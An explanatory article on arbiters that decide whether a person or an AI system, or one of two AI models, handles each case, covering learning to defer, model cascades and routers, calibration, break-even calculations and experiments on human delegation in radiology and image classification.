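# Arbiters that decide which of two fallible agents should act

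## What an arbiter is and where the idea came from

An arbiter is a controller that decides which of two fallible agents acts on a task. The agents may be a person and an AI system, or two AI systems. The arbiter is a separate component whose only output is an allocation, which assigns a case or a period of control to one agent. That agent then does the task, such as driving a robot, reading a scan or writing an answer.

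An arbiter makes sense when the two agents fail on different cases, or when the more reliable one is slow or expensive. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* studied software that grades liver scarring. It found that radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the late stage, while the software was better at diagnosing early scarring. A decision model that chose between them reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74 to 92 percent.

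### An arbiter at work in three settings

The operators of robots that search collapsed buildings are tired and often see little through the dust, and the robots' own software handles rubble badly. In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019) built a "control switcher" that moves control between the operator and an autopilot. It measures the robot's performance during the task and switches control when those measurements indicate that a switch would help. The operator can also switch control. In a simulated arena, people working with the switcher navigated better than people who had to make every switch themselves. On a real robot, the operator and the switcher came into conflict over control.

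A similar choice arises when either software or a doctor could read a medical scan. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, trained an arbiter, which they call a rejector, on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read with and without AI help. On average, the software was 92.0 percent accurate, the radiologists 91.9 percent, and radiologists who saw the software's output 92.3 percent. An arbiter that chose between the software and an unaided radiologist was no more accurate than the software alone. When it could also send a case to a radiologist along with the software's output, accuracy rose to 97.5 percent, with 38 percent of cases going to a human. An arbiter given only the disease in question did just as well, so much of the gain probably comes from learning which reader is best for each disease. The 97.5 percent figure calls for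 some caution because it is the best of many configurations on a small dataset, and because the researchers pooled the radiologists into one average reader, who does not correspond to any actual radiologist.

With language models, the choice is mostly about money. In March 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 cost 3 cents per thousand input tokens (a token is a word or part of one), about 150 times the price of GPT-J, a much smaller model. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *FrugalGPT*, asked cheap models first and paid for GPT-4 only when a scoring program rated the cheaper answers unreliable. GPT-4 was fallible too, and on about 6 percent of a set of financial headlines it was wrong when GPT-J was right.

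### What an arbiter is not

In some systems an agent decides for itself when to ask for help. When a diagnostic model outputs "pass" if it is unsure, the same weakness can affect both its diagnoses and its decisions about when to pass. A separate arbiter can use information about both agents, and its designers can retrain it without changing either one. Sun and colleagues see this as a practical advantage because hospitals often cannot alter a large or proprietary diagnostic model. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026), a survey of the language-model work, also treats the arbiter as a separate layer from the models it selects among. The separation is seldom complete, since many arbiters rely on the confidence that the agents report.

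An arbiter picks one agent's command and passes it on unchanged, while other controllers blend the two agents' commands. If the operator steers left round a pillar and the autopilot steers right, averaging their commands drives the robot into the pillar. Picking one command also makes it easier to establish afterwards who was driving. Robotics researchers often use "shared control" for any cooperation between operator and robot, but Chiou and colleagues use it only for the mixing of inputs.

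A judge that scores answers is closer to an arbiter, and is often part of one. The scoring program in FrugalGPT gives each answer a number between 0 and 1. It forms an arbiter only when combined with a rule that uses this number to decide whether to accept the answer or call the next model.

### When the arbiter decides

Arbiters differ first in when they decide. One that decides before either agent acts can use only the case and what it has learned about the agents. In language-model work, this is called a router. Only one agent has to answer each question, but the router cannot reverse its choice if the answer is bad.

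If the arbiter waits until the first agent has answered, it can inspect that answer. In a cascade, a small, cheap model answers first, and the arbiter decides whether to pass the question to a larger, stronger one. Every question it passes on requires a full run of the large model as well as the small one, so the savings shrink when the small model often fails, as *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) points out.

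An arbiter can also wait for both answers and compare them. LLM-Blender, a system from 2023, ranks finished answers in pairs to find the best. (It can then merge the top answers into a new one, which is blending again.)

Suppose an answer from a cheap model costs 1 unit, an answer from a strong model costs 10, and 30 questions in 100 need the strong model. For those 100 questions, a router that sorts them perfectly costs 370 units, a perfect cascade costs 400, and an arbiter that always collects both answers costs 1,100. The cascade's extra 30 units pay for seeing the cheap model's answers to the hard questions. Whether that is worth paying depends on how much easier it is to spot a bad answer than a hard question.

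The timing of the decision also affects which agents the arbiter can choose. A router can pick any model from a large pool, while a conventional cascade tries models in a fixed order. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) proposes a hybrid in which, after each answer, the arbiter either stops or calls any model it has not yet tried.

An arbiter can wait for both agents only while their outputs are proposals. It can compare two radiologists' readings of the same scan before choosing one, but it cannot let two drivers steer the same car through a corner and then choose between them.

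### Single cases and continuing control

When an arbiter allocates chest X-rays, each is a separate case, and who reads one does not affect the next. Driving a robot is continuing control, in which each allocation changes the situation for the next one, and the arbiter has to decide when to give control back as well as when to take it away. Every handover, or transfer of control during the task, takes time or attention or leads to errors, because whoever takes over has to work out what is going on. An arbiter that picks the better driver at every instant can therefore do worse than one that rarely switches. The Simplex design also allocates continuing control, with a simple, well-tested controller taking over when the usual one leaves safe limits.

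Long tasks given to AI agents have features of both. A request to book a trip looks like one case, but it takes many steps, some of which need the user's consent. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that an agent that asks for a decision has to allow for a slow reply and for actions already under way.

### Confidence, calibration and threshold

Many arbiters compare a number with a threshold. The number is often a confidence, an estimate of the chance that an agent's answer is right. The agent's answer stands if the number falls on one side of the threshold, and the case goes elsewhere if it falls on the other.

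Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual success. A model is calibrated at 80 percent if it is right in about 80 of every 100 cases to which it gives that confidence. If it is right in only 60, it is overconfident, and a threshold of 75 percent will let through far more errors than the designer intended. One wrong answer at 80 percent doesn't show whether a model is calibrated, because calibration can only be judged over many cases.

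An arbiter needs more than calibration. A model that is right on 92 percent of scans and reports 92 percent confidence on every scan is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help the arbiter choose which scans to pass on.

Breast-cancer screening shows the effect of moving a threshold. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* covers 122,969 Norwegian examinations, which software scored from 1 to 10 for suspicion of cancer. In normal practice two radiologists read every examination independently, and screening found cancer in 0.61 percent. If the software had cleared every examination scoring 5 or less, the radiologists' reading would have halved and the detection rate would have been 0.60 percent. If it had cleared everything up to 9, the rate would have dropped to 0.53 percent, or roughly a hundred fewer cancers found in that group. These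 are estimates from old records. The score ranks suspicion and is not a probability, but a threshold works on any number that puts the cases in a useful order.

The software's confidence can also serve as the test. The ASCO Post's *Hybrid AI Approach With Uncertainty Quantification for Mammography Reading* describes a Dutch study in which the software's decision stood if its confidence was high; otherwise, two radiologists read the mammogram. Applied Radiology's *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy* (2025) reports that, over 41,469 past examinations, this rule would have cut the radiologists' workload by 38 percent with comparable rates of recall and cancer detection.

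### Origins

The threshold is the oldest part of the idea. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, studied pattern-recognition systems that may refuse to answer. Under Chow's rule, the system finds the most probable answer and rejects the case if that probability falls below a threshold. The relative penalties for an error and a rejection determine the threshold, and a higher threshold gives fewer errors but more rejections. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of answer. Chow's theory assigns a penalty to rejection but doesn't specify who handles a rejected case.

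The idea of choosing between agents came from computer science, where no single algorithm is best on every problem. *The Algorithm Selection Problem* (Rice, 1975), a Purdue University report that appeared in print in 1976, described the choice of algorithm as a mapping from measurable features of a problem to the algorithm that should perform best on it, which would now be called a router.

Mixed-initiative systems extended the idea to a person and a computer working together, each contributing what it does best when that is most useful. Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described LookOut, a Microsoft program that scanned incoming e-mail and estimated the probability *p* that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. Horvitz derived the threshold for acting from the benefit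 *b* of acting when the user wants the service and the harm *h* of acting when the user does not, each compared with doing nothing. Acting beats doing nothing when *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *h*, or equivalently when *p* is above *h* / (*h* + *b*). If an unwanted calendar window is three times as bad as a wanted one is good, the program should act only when *p* is above 75 percent. The harm is greater when the user is deep in other work, which raises the threshold. Asking needlessly usually does less harm than acting wrongly, so asking is the best option when *p* is between one threshold for asking and a higher one for acting.

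LookOut dealt with one user at a time. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes what can go wrong when a user does not reply and other people are waiting. Adjustable autonomy is the study of agents that vary how independently they act, usually by transferring decisions to people and taking them back. The Electric Elves were software assistants that rescheduled meetings, among other chores, for a research group at the University of Southern California. At first, each assistant learned a fixed rule for when to leave a decision to its user, and then waited indefinitely for the reply while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant decided alone. One assistant then wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another followed a learned rule and postponed a meeting almost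 50 times, five minutes at a time.

The remedy was to plan a sequence of transfers in advance. An assistant might ask the user, delay the meeting to allow more time for a reply, ask again, and then decide for itself. To choose a sequence, it weighed the likely quality of each party's decision, the chance of a reply, and the burden of waiting on everyone else.

Learning to defer added a second agent to Chow's reject option. Deferral means passing a case from an AI to a person or another model. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, imagine a model that is poor at detecting melanoma without pigment, working with a doctor who is even worse at it. A reject rule would pass the case on because it depends only on the model's uncertainty. Their rule compares the two agents, so the model answers despite its uncertainty. They also proved that rejection is a special case of deferral,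 in which the second agent's expected loss is the same on every case. In their design the model itself decides when to defer, whereas Sun and colleagues used a separate rejector. Madras and colleagues tested the idea on partly synthetic data, and the plain two-way choice failed with Sun's real radiologists, which is a reason for caution about the theory's promise.

With paid access to language models, the same trade-off came to involve money. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) treats FrugalGPT as the original cascade for commercial language models, although FrugalGPT itself cites older cascades for prediction tasks with a fixed set of labels. Routers such as RouteLLM, which learns from people's preferences between answers, soon followed. The older question from adjustable autonomy has also returned now that AI agents carry out long tasks. *Open Challenges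 and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* lists deciding when to act, ask, wait or transfer control among the field's current challenges, and warns that passing a decision to a person does little good if that person lacks the context, time or expertise to make it.

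## Checking whether an arbiter could beat both agents

A designer can estimate what an arbiter could gain before building one. This requires past cases that both agents have answered and for which the right answers are known. Suppose there are 1,000 such cases. Both agents are right on 700, only A is right on 150, only B is right on 80, and both are wrong on 70.

A gets 85 percent of the 1,000 cases right, and B gets 78 percent. A is therefore the best single agent, the one that is right more often when it handles every case, so an arbiter has to score above 85 percent to beat both agents. The oracle, a hypothetical arbiter that always picks a correct agent when there is one, scores 93 percent. Both agents are wrong in the remaining 70 cases, so no arbiter can get those right.

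### The break-even point

The arbiter's choice affects the score only in the 230 cases where exactly one agent is right. If it picks correctly in a share *q* of them, it gets 700 + 230*q* cases right. This beats A's 850 only if *q* is above 150/230, or about 65 percent. An arbiter that tossed a coin would score 81.5 percent, which is worse than leaving everything to A. One that picked correctly 80 percent of the time would score 88.4 percent.

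In general, the break-even share is the number of cases that only the better agent gets right, divided by the number that exactly one agent gets right. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) uses the same ratio for yes-or-no decisions, where one agent must be right whenever the two disagree. When there are more than two possible answers, the agents can disagree and both be wrong, and the ratio excludes those cases.

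The same calculation applies to an arbiter that normally uses A and sometimes switches to B. A switch can correct an error A would have made, introduce one A would have avoided, or make no difference. The arbiter beats A if its switches correct more errors than they introduce. If it switches on 60 of the 80 cases that only B gets right, and on 30 of the 150 that only A gets right, it gets 30 more cases right than A and scores 88 percent.

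The break-even share depends on how the two agents' errors overlap as well as on their accuracies. In every row below, A still scores 85 percent and B 78 percent over 1,000 cases.

| How the errors overlap | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong | Oracle | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is never right when A is wrong | 70 | 0 | 150 | 85% | cannot beat A |
| The example above | 150 | 80 | 70 | 93% | 65% |
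| Independent errors | 187 | 117 | 33 | 96.7% | 62% |
| Never both wrong | 220 | 150 | 0 | 100% | 59% |

The oracle's score is an upper bound that can be misleading. Suppose two language models each have an independent 80 percent chance of answering any question correctly. The oracle scores 96 percent because it picks with hindsight. A router has to choose before either model answers, with no information about which will be right, so it scores 80 percent.

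### Why calibrated confidence is not enough

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no rule based only on the agents' stated probabilities is safe in general, even if both agents are calibrated. This includes the obvious rule for disputed cases, which is to follow the more confident agent.

Their theorem concerns yes-or-no questions. Each agent reports a calibrated probability that the answer is yes, and when acting alone it answers yes if that probability is above one half. A *collaboration strategy* is a rule that chooses an answer from the agents' probabilities and always gives the same answer for the same probabilities. Examples include following the more confident agent and averaging the probabilities.

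Peng and colleagues call a strategy *reliable* if it is at least as accurate as the least accurate agent in every setting. They call it *non-collaborative* if it always gives the same agent's answer, apart from ties at exactly one half and cases where another agent reports exactly 0 or 1. They prove that every reliable strategy is non-collaborative. An arbiter that sees only the two probabilities, and sometimes follows A and sometimes B, will therefore do worse than both agents in some setting.

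A set of 35 cases is enough to defeat the rule of following the more confident agent:

| Cases | A's probability of yes | B's probability of yes | Truth | Who is right | Result of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | no | B | wrong |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | no | A | wrong |
| 27 | 0.9 | 0.9 | yes | both | right |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | yes | neither | wrong |

A reports 0.9 in 30 cases, of which 27 are yes, and 0.4 in five cases, of which two are yes. B has the same totals, with the roles reversed in the cases where they disagree, so both agents are calibrated. Each agent alone gets 30 of the 35 cases right. In the six disputed cases, the rule follows the agent that reports 0.9 over the one that reports 0.4, because 0.9 is further from one half, and it is wrong each time. It gets 27 cases right, fewer than either agent.

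An arbiter that had learned from past cases how the two agents' reports go together would pick the less confident agent whenever they disagreed. It would get 33 right, as many as the oracle. A's 0.9 is accurate on average over 30 cases, but in the three where B reports 0.4 the answer is never yes. Calibration describes each agent separately and gives no information about such combinations. (A program free to give its own answer could get all 35 right by answering yes when the agents agree and no when they disagree. An arbiter cannot, since in the last two cases both agents answer no.)

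The proof of the theorem constructs a bad setting for any strategy that does not always side with the same agent. Such a strategy must go against B for some pair of reports. Suppose it answers yes when A reports 0.9 and B reports 0.4. The construction then has 32 cases:

- In 3 cases the agents make exactly these reports, and the truth is no.
- In 27 cases A reports 0.9, B is certain of yes, and the truth is yes.
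- In 2 cases A is certain of yes, B reports 0.4, and the truth is yes.

Both agents are calibrated. A answers yes throughout and gets 29 right, while B gets 30 right. The strategy is wrong on the first three cases, so it gets at most 29 right, which is no better than A and worse than B. The strategy must also disagree with A for some pair of reports, and a second construction of the same kind makes it worse than A and no better than B. Mixing the two settings in equal parts keeps both agents calibrated and leaves the strategy worse than both. The same method works for any pair of reports strictly between 0 and 1, with the numbers of cases adjusted to keep the agents calibrated. Ties at one half need a separate argument.

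The theorem shows that bad settings exist, but not how common they are. It also depends on scoring answers as right or wrong. If agents are instead scored by the squared error of their probabilities, averaging those probabilities never does worse than the worst agent. Peng and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to questions with more than two possible answers.

### What gets round the theorem

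One solution is to assume that yes and no are equally common and that the agents' reports are independent once the truth is fixed. The arbiter can then multiply the odds. A's 0.9 amounts to odds of 9 to 1 in favour of yes, and B's 0.4 to odds of 2 to 3, so the combined odds are 6 to 1. Following A, the more confident agent, is then the best choice. Condorcet's jury theorem also relies on independence. If jurors err independently and each is right more often than not, a majority vote is more accurate than any one of them.

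People and machines are rarely that independent. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, had people and image-recognition programs label 4,800 images, some with added noise. They estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person's underlying confidence in the labels and a program's, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two programs. A person and a program are therefore a more promising pair than two people or two programs, but they still share many errors. The study tested complementarity by checking whether a mixed pair beat both a pair of people and a pair of programs, not whether it beat the best single agent.

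The overlap can be greater with language models. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The errors correlated at 0.96 on a benchmark of questions about future events and at 0.22 on the results of 43 survey experiments. Prompting the model to reason against the consensus lowered these correlations to 0.50 and −0.34, respectively. No other prompt they tried produced a negative correlation.

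They show mathematically why the sign of the correlation matters to someone with no record of the AI's accuracy. If the two agents' errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, and the AI's forecasts track the truth to at least some known minimum degree, those forecasts can always be used to improve on the human's. If the errors are positively correlated, this is guaranteed only when their covariance is below δ × *v*, where δ is the smallest covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth that the decision-maker thinks possible, and *v* is the share of the variance in the human's forecasts that is noise. A good human forecaster has a small *v*, so even a little shared error removes the guarantee. The guarantee also covers only beating the human, and the AI alone may be more accurate than the human.

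The theorem also has an exception when one agent is certain. A calibrated agent that reports exactly 0 or 1 is right, whatever the other agent reports. An arbiter can therefore follow one agent by default and let the other overrule it only when the other is certain, for instance when a radiologist notices that a scan belongs to a different patient. A report of 0.95 is not enough, because it may be badly wrong in just those cases where the other agent disagrees.

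The remaining way to check is to collect data on how the two agents' errors are related, which the break-even calculation also needs. Methods for learning to defer train on such data. Peng and colleagues consider this the most promising route for people working with AI, because nobody can guarantee that a person and an AI will err independently.

### Each agent needs cases where it is better

Joint data helps only if it reveals cases where the weaker agent is the better choice. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) divides cases into kinds and gives the human and the algorithm an average loss, or size of error, on each kind. A weight describes how far the final decision follows the human. For an arbiter, this is the share of cases of that kind that go to the human.

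They prove that complementarity is impossible if one agent is at least as good as the other on every kind of case. It is also impossible if the weight is the same for every kind, as when an arbiter sends a random 30 percent of cases to the human. The same is true if each agent's loss is constant across kinds, as it was when the router chose between two models that erred at random.

Their general condition simplifies when the algorithm is the better single agent. Let *p* be the frequency of a kind of case, *w* the share of those cases that goes to the human, and *h* and *a* the human's and the algorithm's losses on them. The combination beats the algorithm exactly when the sum of *p* × *w* × (*h* − *a*) over all kinds is negative, which means the human must do better than the algorithm, on average, on the cases the human receives. This is the earlier count of rescued and spoiled cases, adjusted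 for the size of each error.

Donahue and colleagues illustrate the point with doctors who grade the severity of a disease and are off by 0.75 grades on average, while an algorithm is off by 0.5. Patients are of two equally common kinds. In one version, the doctors' losses are 1 on the first kind and 0.5 on the second, and the algorithm's are 0.35 and 0.65. Giving the better agent a weight of three-quarters on each kind produces an average loss of 0.53, which is worse than the algorithm alone. In another version, the averages are the same but the agents differ more, with losses of 1.15 and 0.35 for the doctors and 0.2 and 0.8 for the algorithm. The same weights now produce an average loss of 0.45, which is better than either agent alone. To match the algorithm alone, an arbiter would have to send at least 81 percent of cases to the better agent in the first version, but only 68 percent in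 the second.

An arbiter can beat both agents even when they find the same cases hard. In another example, both do worse on the first kind of patient, but the combined loss is still 0.45 because the doctors make almost no errors on the second kind. The arbiter's advantage depends on how much the gap between the agents changes from one kind of patient to another. This is compatible with Byun and Wilder's result, which concerns what a decision-maker can guarantee without knowing how good the AI is.

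A complementary system lowers the average loss, but it cannot lower the loss on every kind of case below what the human achieves alone. That would require the algorithm to be better than the human on every kind, and then no combination could beat the algorithm. In the version with the larger differences, the loss for the second kind of patient rises from 0.35 with doctors alone to 0.46. If the kinds coincide with sex or ethnicity, part of the average gain comes at one group's expense.

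### Evidence from experiments with people

The largest body of evidence concerns people who receive advice from an AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The effect sizes are given as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation and corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

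The combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the best single agent, meaning whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The results varied widely, and among the decision tasks scored by accuracy, 140 of 315 effect sizes still favoured the combination over both agents.

The benefit of combining people and AI depended largely on which performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI did, the combination performed worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was 73 percent accurate on each. In classifying bird photographs, people scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI. In detecting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was still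 below the AI's 73 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, though they did not test this explanation.

The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to search the literature, read the papers and extract the numbers. By October 2026 it covered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier study. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 effect sizes, since few experiments tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments. The researchers checked the agents' work on just 30 papers at each stage.

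These results are only indirect evidence about arbiters. In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 study, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, so one of the agents was also the arbiter. Seeing the AI's answer may change the person's own, and they may settle on an answer that neither would have reached alone. A negative average therefore shows that people often combine advice with their own judgement badly. A separate controller with records of both agents' errors could do better, or it could do worse if it lacked information that the person had.

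*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a response to the 2024 study, argues that poor conditions for learning kept people in these experiments from adapting how they worked with the AI. Much like the strategies in the No Free Lunch theorem, someone who never finds out which answers were right has two opinions but no record of how they are related.

Only three experiments in the 2024 study fixed the division of labour in advance, and their average effect was positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero (*g* = 0.22, interval −0.42 to 0.87). One, by Hemmer and colleagues, allocated whole cases. Their model classified images and also estimated how a person would classify each one, then kept the images on which its own confidence was higher and sent the rest to a person. The combination scored 84 percent, against 67 percent for people alone and 75 percent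 for the AI. In the 2026 analysis, some division of labour was again associated with better results, but the comparison was exploratory and the experiments differed in other ways.

A more direct test of arbitration found a much smaller gain. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave the same questions to more than 420 people and to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The questions tested knowledge, fact-finding, reading long documents and detecting deception. The arbiter used the calibrated confidence of both parties, with thresholds fitted on separate questions. On 952 test questions, the AI scored 68.9 percent, a majority vote of the people scored 49.9 percent, and the arbiter scored 69.3 percent, about four more correct answers than the AI alone.

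The break-even calculation makes this result less surprising. The AI was wrong and the people right on only 8.9 percent of questions, so a perfect arbiter would have scored about 78 percent. Because the AI was so much better overall, the arbiter had to pick the right party in at least three-quarters of the cases where only one was right to break even. The AI's confidence helped little because its distribution was similar for right and wrong answers.

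Xu and colleagues also tried to improve the weaker agent. On the questions where the AI was least confident, they showed people its two likeliest answers with short explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, just above the AI's 37.7 percent. Most of the gain came on questions the AI already had right, and the improvement on those it had wrong was not statistically significant. This kind of help mainly turns cases that only the AI gets right into cases that both get right, which lowers the break-even share but hardly raises the oracle's score.

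## Choosing who makes the allocation

Even when past cases show that two agents could do better together, someone or something still has to allocate each new case. A separate arbiter can do this. The person can also decide which cases to delegate to the AI, as robot operators do when they switch modes themselves. Or the AI can keep the cases it is confident about and defer the rest to the person, as a coding agent does when it decides whether to ask for approval.

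In principle, either agent could allocate cases perfectly if it knew exactly which ones it would get wrong. It would pass those on and keep the rest. It would need no information about the other agent, because passing on a case it would get wrong cannot lower accuracy. In practice, a person who delegates needs a good sense of their own limits and has to look at every case first, which uses up much of the time that delegation could save. An AI that defers needs a confidence score that is lower on the cases it gets wrong. A separate arbiter can use records of both agents, but its designers have to collect them.

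### People and an AI classifying images

In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) compared delegation by people with deferral by an AI. In August 2018 they recruited 449 workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker classified the same 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects. For each photograph, they chose from ten categories, each illustrated with 13 example pictures. The AI was GoogLeNet Inception v3, a neural network trained to recognise such images. Workers earned 50 cents plus 5 cents for each correct answer, and the task took about an hour.

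One group worked alone. A second group could press a button to delegate an image to the AI. These workers knew the AI's overall accuracy but did not see its answers, and they earned 5 cents for a correct answer, whether it was theirs or the AI's. A third group classified every image without help, and the researchers afterwards paired each worker with the AI. The AI's answer counted if its score was at least 0.717, the average accuracy of the people working alone. Otherwise the worker's answer counted.

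| Arrangement | Workers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 149 | 71.7% |
| AI alone | none | 77.0% |
| People may delegate to the AI | 154 | 74.0% |
| AI defers to people | 146 | 87.0% |

People who could delegate to the AI still did worse than the AI alone, and their lead over people without the button was not statistically significant. When the AI deferred to people instead, the result came close to the oracle's 89.9 percent. Only three of the 146 pairs did worse than the AI alone, so even weak workers were useful to it. The exact threshold mattered little, since any value between 0.65 and 0.81 gave more than 84 percent.

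Fügener and colleagues describe the successful arrangement as the AI delegating, but the network only produced scores. The researchers used other people's results to set the threshold and applied it from outside the network, which is close to having a separate arbiter that uses only the AI's confidence. The pairing was also simulated, and no worker received only the difficult images, so the experiment could not show whether receiving only those images would change how people work.

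### Why people delegated badly

The researchers measured the difficulty of an image by the share of people working alone who got it right. On the 59 easier images, which at least 70 percent of people got right, workers delegated more often as difficulty rose. On the 41 harder ones, difficulty made no detectable difference to how often they delegated.

There were three possible explanations: workers might not want to use the AI, might not have thought of a good rule, or might not know which images they would get wrong. The researchers ran a second experiment, with 453 new workers, to separate these explanations. Everyone rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. One group could delegate as before. The researchers advised another group to delegate every image they rated below 4, and automatically delegated any image that the last group rated below 4.

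| Group | Images delegated | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Free to delegate | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Advised to follow the rule | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Rule applied automatically | 33.5% | 77.5% |

With the rule, people matched the AI's 77 percent but did not significantly exceed it. Fügener and colleagues conclude that people lacked metaknowledge, the ability to judge what they know. Workers' certainty tracked the difficulty of the easier images but not of the harder ones. They still had some sense of their limits. Among the images that the first group kept, they were right on 87 percent of those with the highest certainty rating and 43 percent of those with the lowest.

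Workers consistently delegated the images they felt unsure about, and delegated more than twice as many once they had a rule. This rules out a general refusal to use the AI, but some aversion to algorithms may remain. Workers whose uncertain images went to the AI automatically tended to report higher certainty regardless of difficulty, possibly to keep the images for themselves. In a later experiment with 289 workers, the median worker delegated one image in 100, although average accuracy was about 54 percent and the AI would have scored 77 percent. Overconfidence or a preference for doing the work themselves could explain this.

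Feedback did not help. Half of those 289 workers saw their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct one after every image. They delegated 12.4 percent of images, compared with 12.0 percent for the others, and the two groups were about equally accurate. An earlier draft, *Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI* (2019), describes another feedback experiment that also didn't increase delegation or improve results.

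Deferral by the AI still worked when the researchers reduced the images' resolution. The AI's accuracy fell to 54 percent, and people scored 48 percent alone and 51 percent when they could delegate. Deferral with a threshold of 0.50 scored nine points higher than the AI alone. The researchers found that threshold by trying every value on the same data, but nearly all the other values also scored higher than either agent alone.

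### Helping people to delegate

Better information about the task and the AI may help more than feedback does. In *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) asked 240 people in the United States to use a person's age, education, occupation and working hours to judge whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants decided which of 12 cases to delegate to the AI, then classified all 12 themselves so the researchers could compare their answers with the AI's.

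Some participants could look up how income varied with each attribute, such as occupation. Others could look up how the AI's accuracy varied with each attribute. A third group had both kinds of information, and a fourth had neither. Compared with the fourth group, either kind alone raised accuracy by about two percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and both together raised it by 7.2 points.

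Participants with both kinds of information did not delegate significantly more cases to the better agent than those with none, so they must have chosen better cases to delegate. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that people need the first kind of information to judge themselves and the second to judge the AI. The information also made the task more mentally demanding. The statistical tests compare groups of people with one another, not with the harder standard of the AI working alone.

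### When a language model allocates

GoogLeNet was a good delegator because its scores were informative. The accuracy estimated from those scores averaged 76.9 percent across the 100 images, and GoogLeNet got 77 right. Language models do not always have such a useful measure of their own reliability.

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) tested models with a game in which they either answer a question or delegate it to a teammate. It found only limited self-knowledge. In one response, a model reasoned that it should answer because it had been right 64 percent of the time and its teammate 36 percent, but then delegated the question.

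Xu and colleagues' study of GPT-5-mini found a similar weakness. On three sets of questions about detecting deception, no measure of the model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than chance. Across all the questions, rules that used only the AI's confidence and rules that also used the person's scored 0.1 to 0.4 points higher than the AI alone. The study was too small to distinguish these gains from zero, so it doesn't show whether adding the person's confidence is worthwhile. Adding it also requires asking the person about every case.

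Xu and colleagues also gave the model a larger role. GPT-5-mini took the questions it was least confident about, divided each into about nine smaller ones, passed roughly a fifth of these to people, and then combined all the answers. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long documents and by 10 points on fact-finding, but fell by 42 points on graduate-level science questions. These figures come from only 122 questions across eight datasets.

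This approach brought no improvement on the deception task, which was to decide whether an AI in a conversation was behaving suspiciously. The problem was the model's questions rather than its confidence. Given a conversation about gardening, it asked the people helping it about gardening, and never asked whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. An agent that allocates parts of a task also decides what the other agent sees. A separate arbiter that forwards the original case avoids this problem, and it can use signals other than the model's stated confidence. Xu and colleagues suggest measuring the model's internal activity, which might reveal confident errors.

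### Radiologists who see the AI's prediction

Many organisations avoid allocation by showing the AI's output to a person, who then makes every decision. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested this with 227 professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. The radiologists saw the X-ray either alone or with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image. Because many chest conditions have no definitive test, the researchers compared each reading with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

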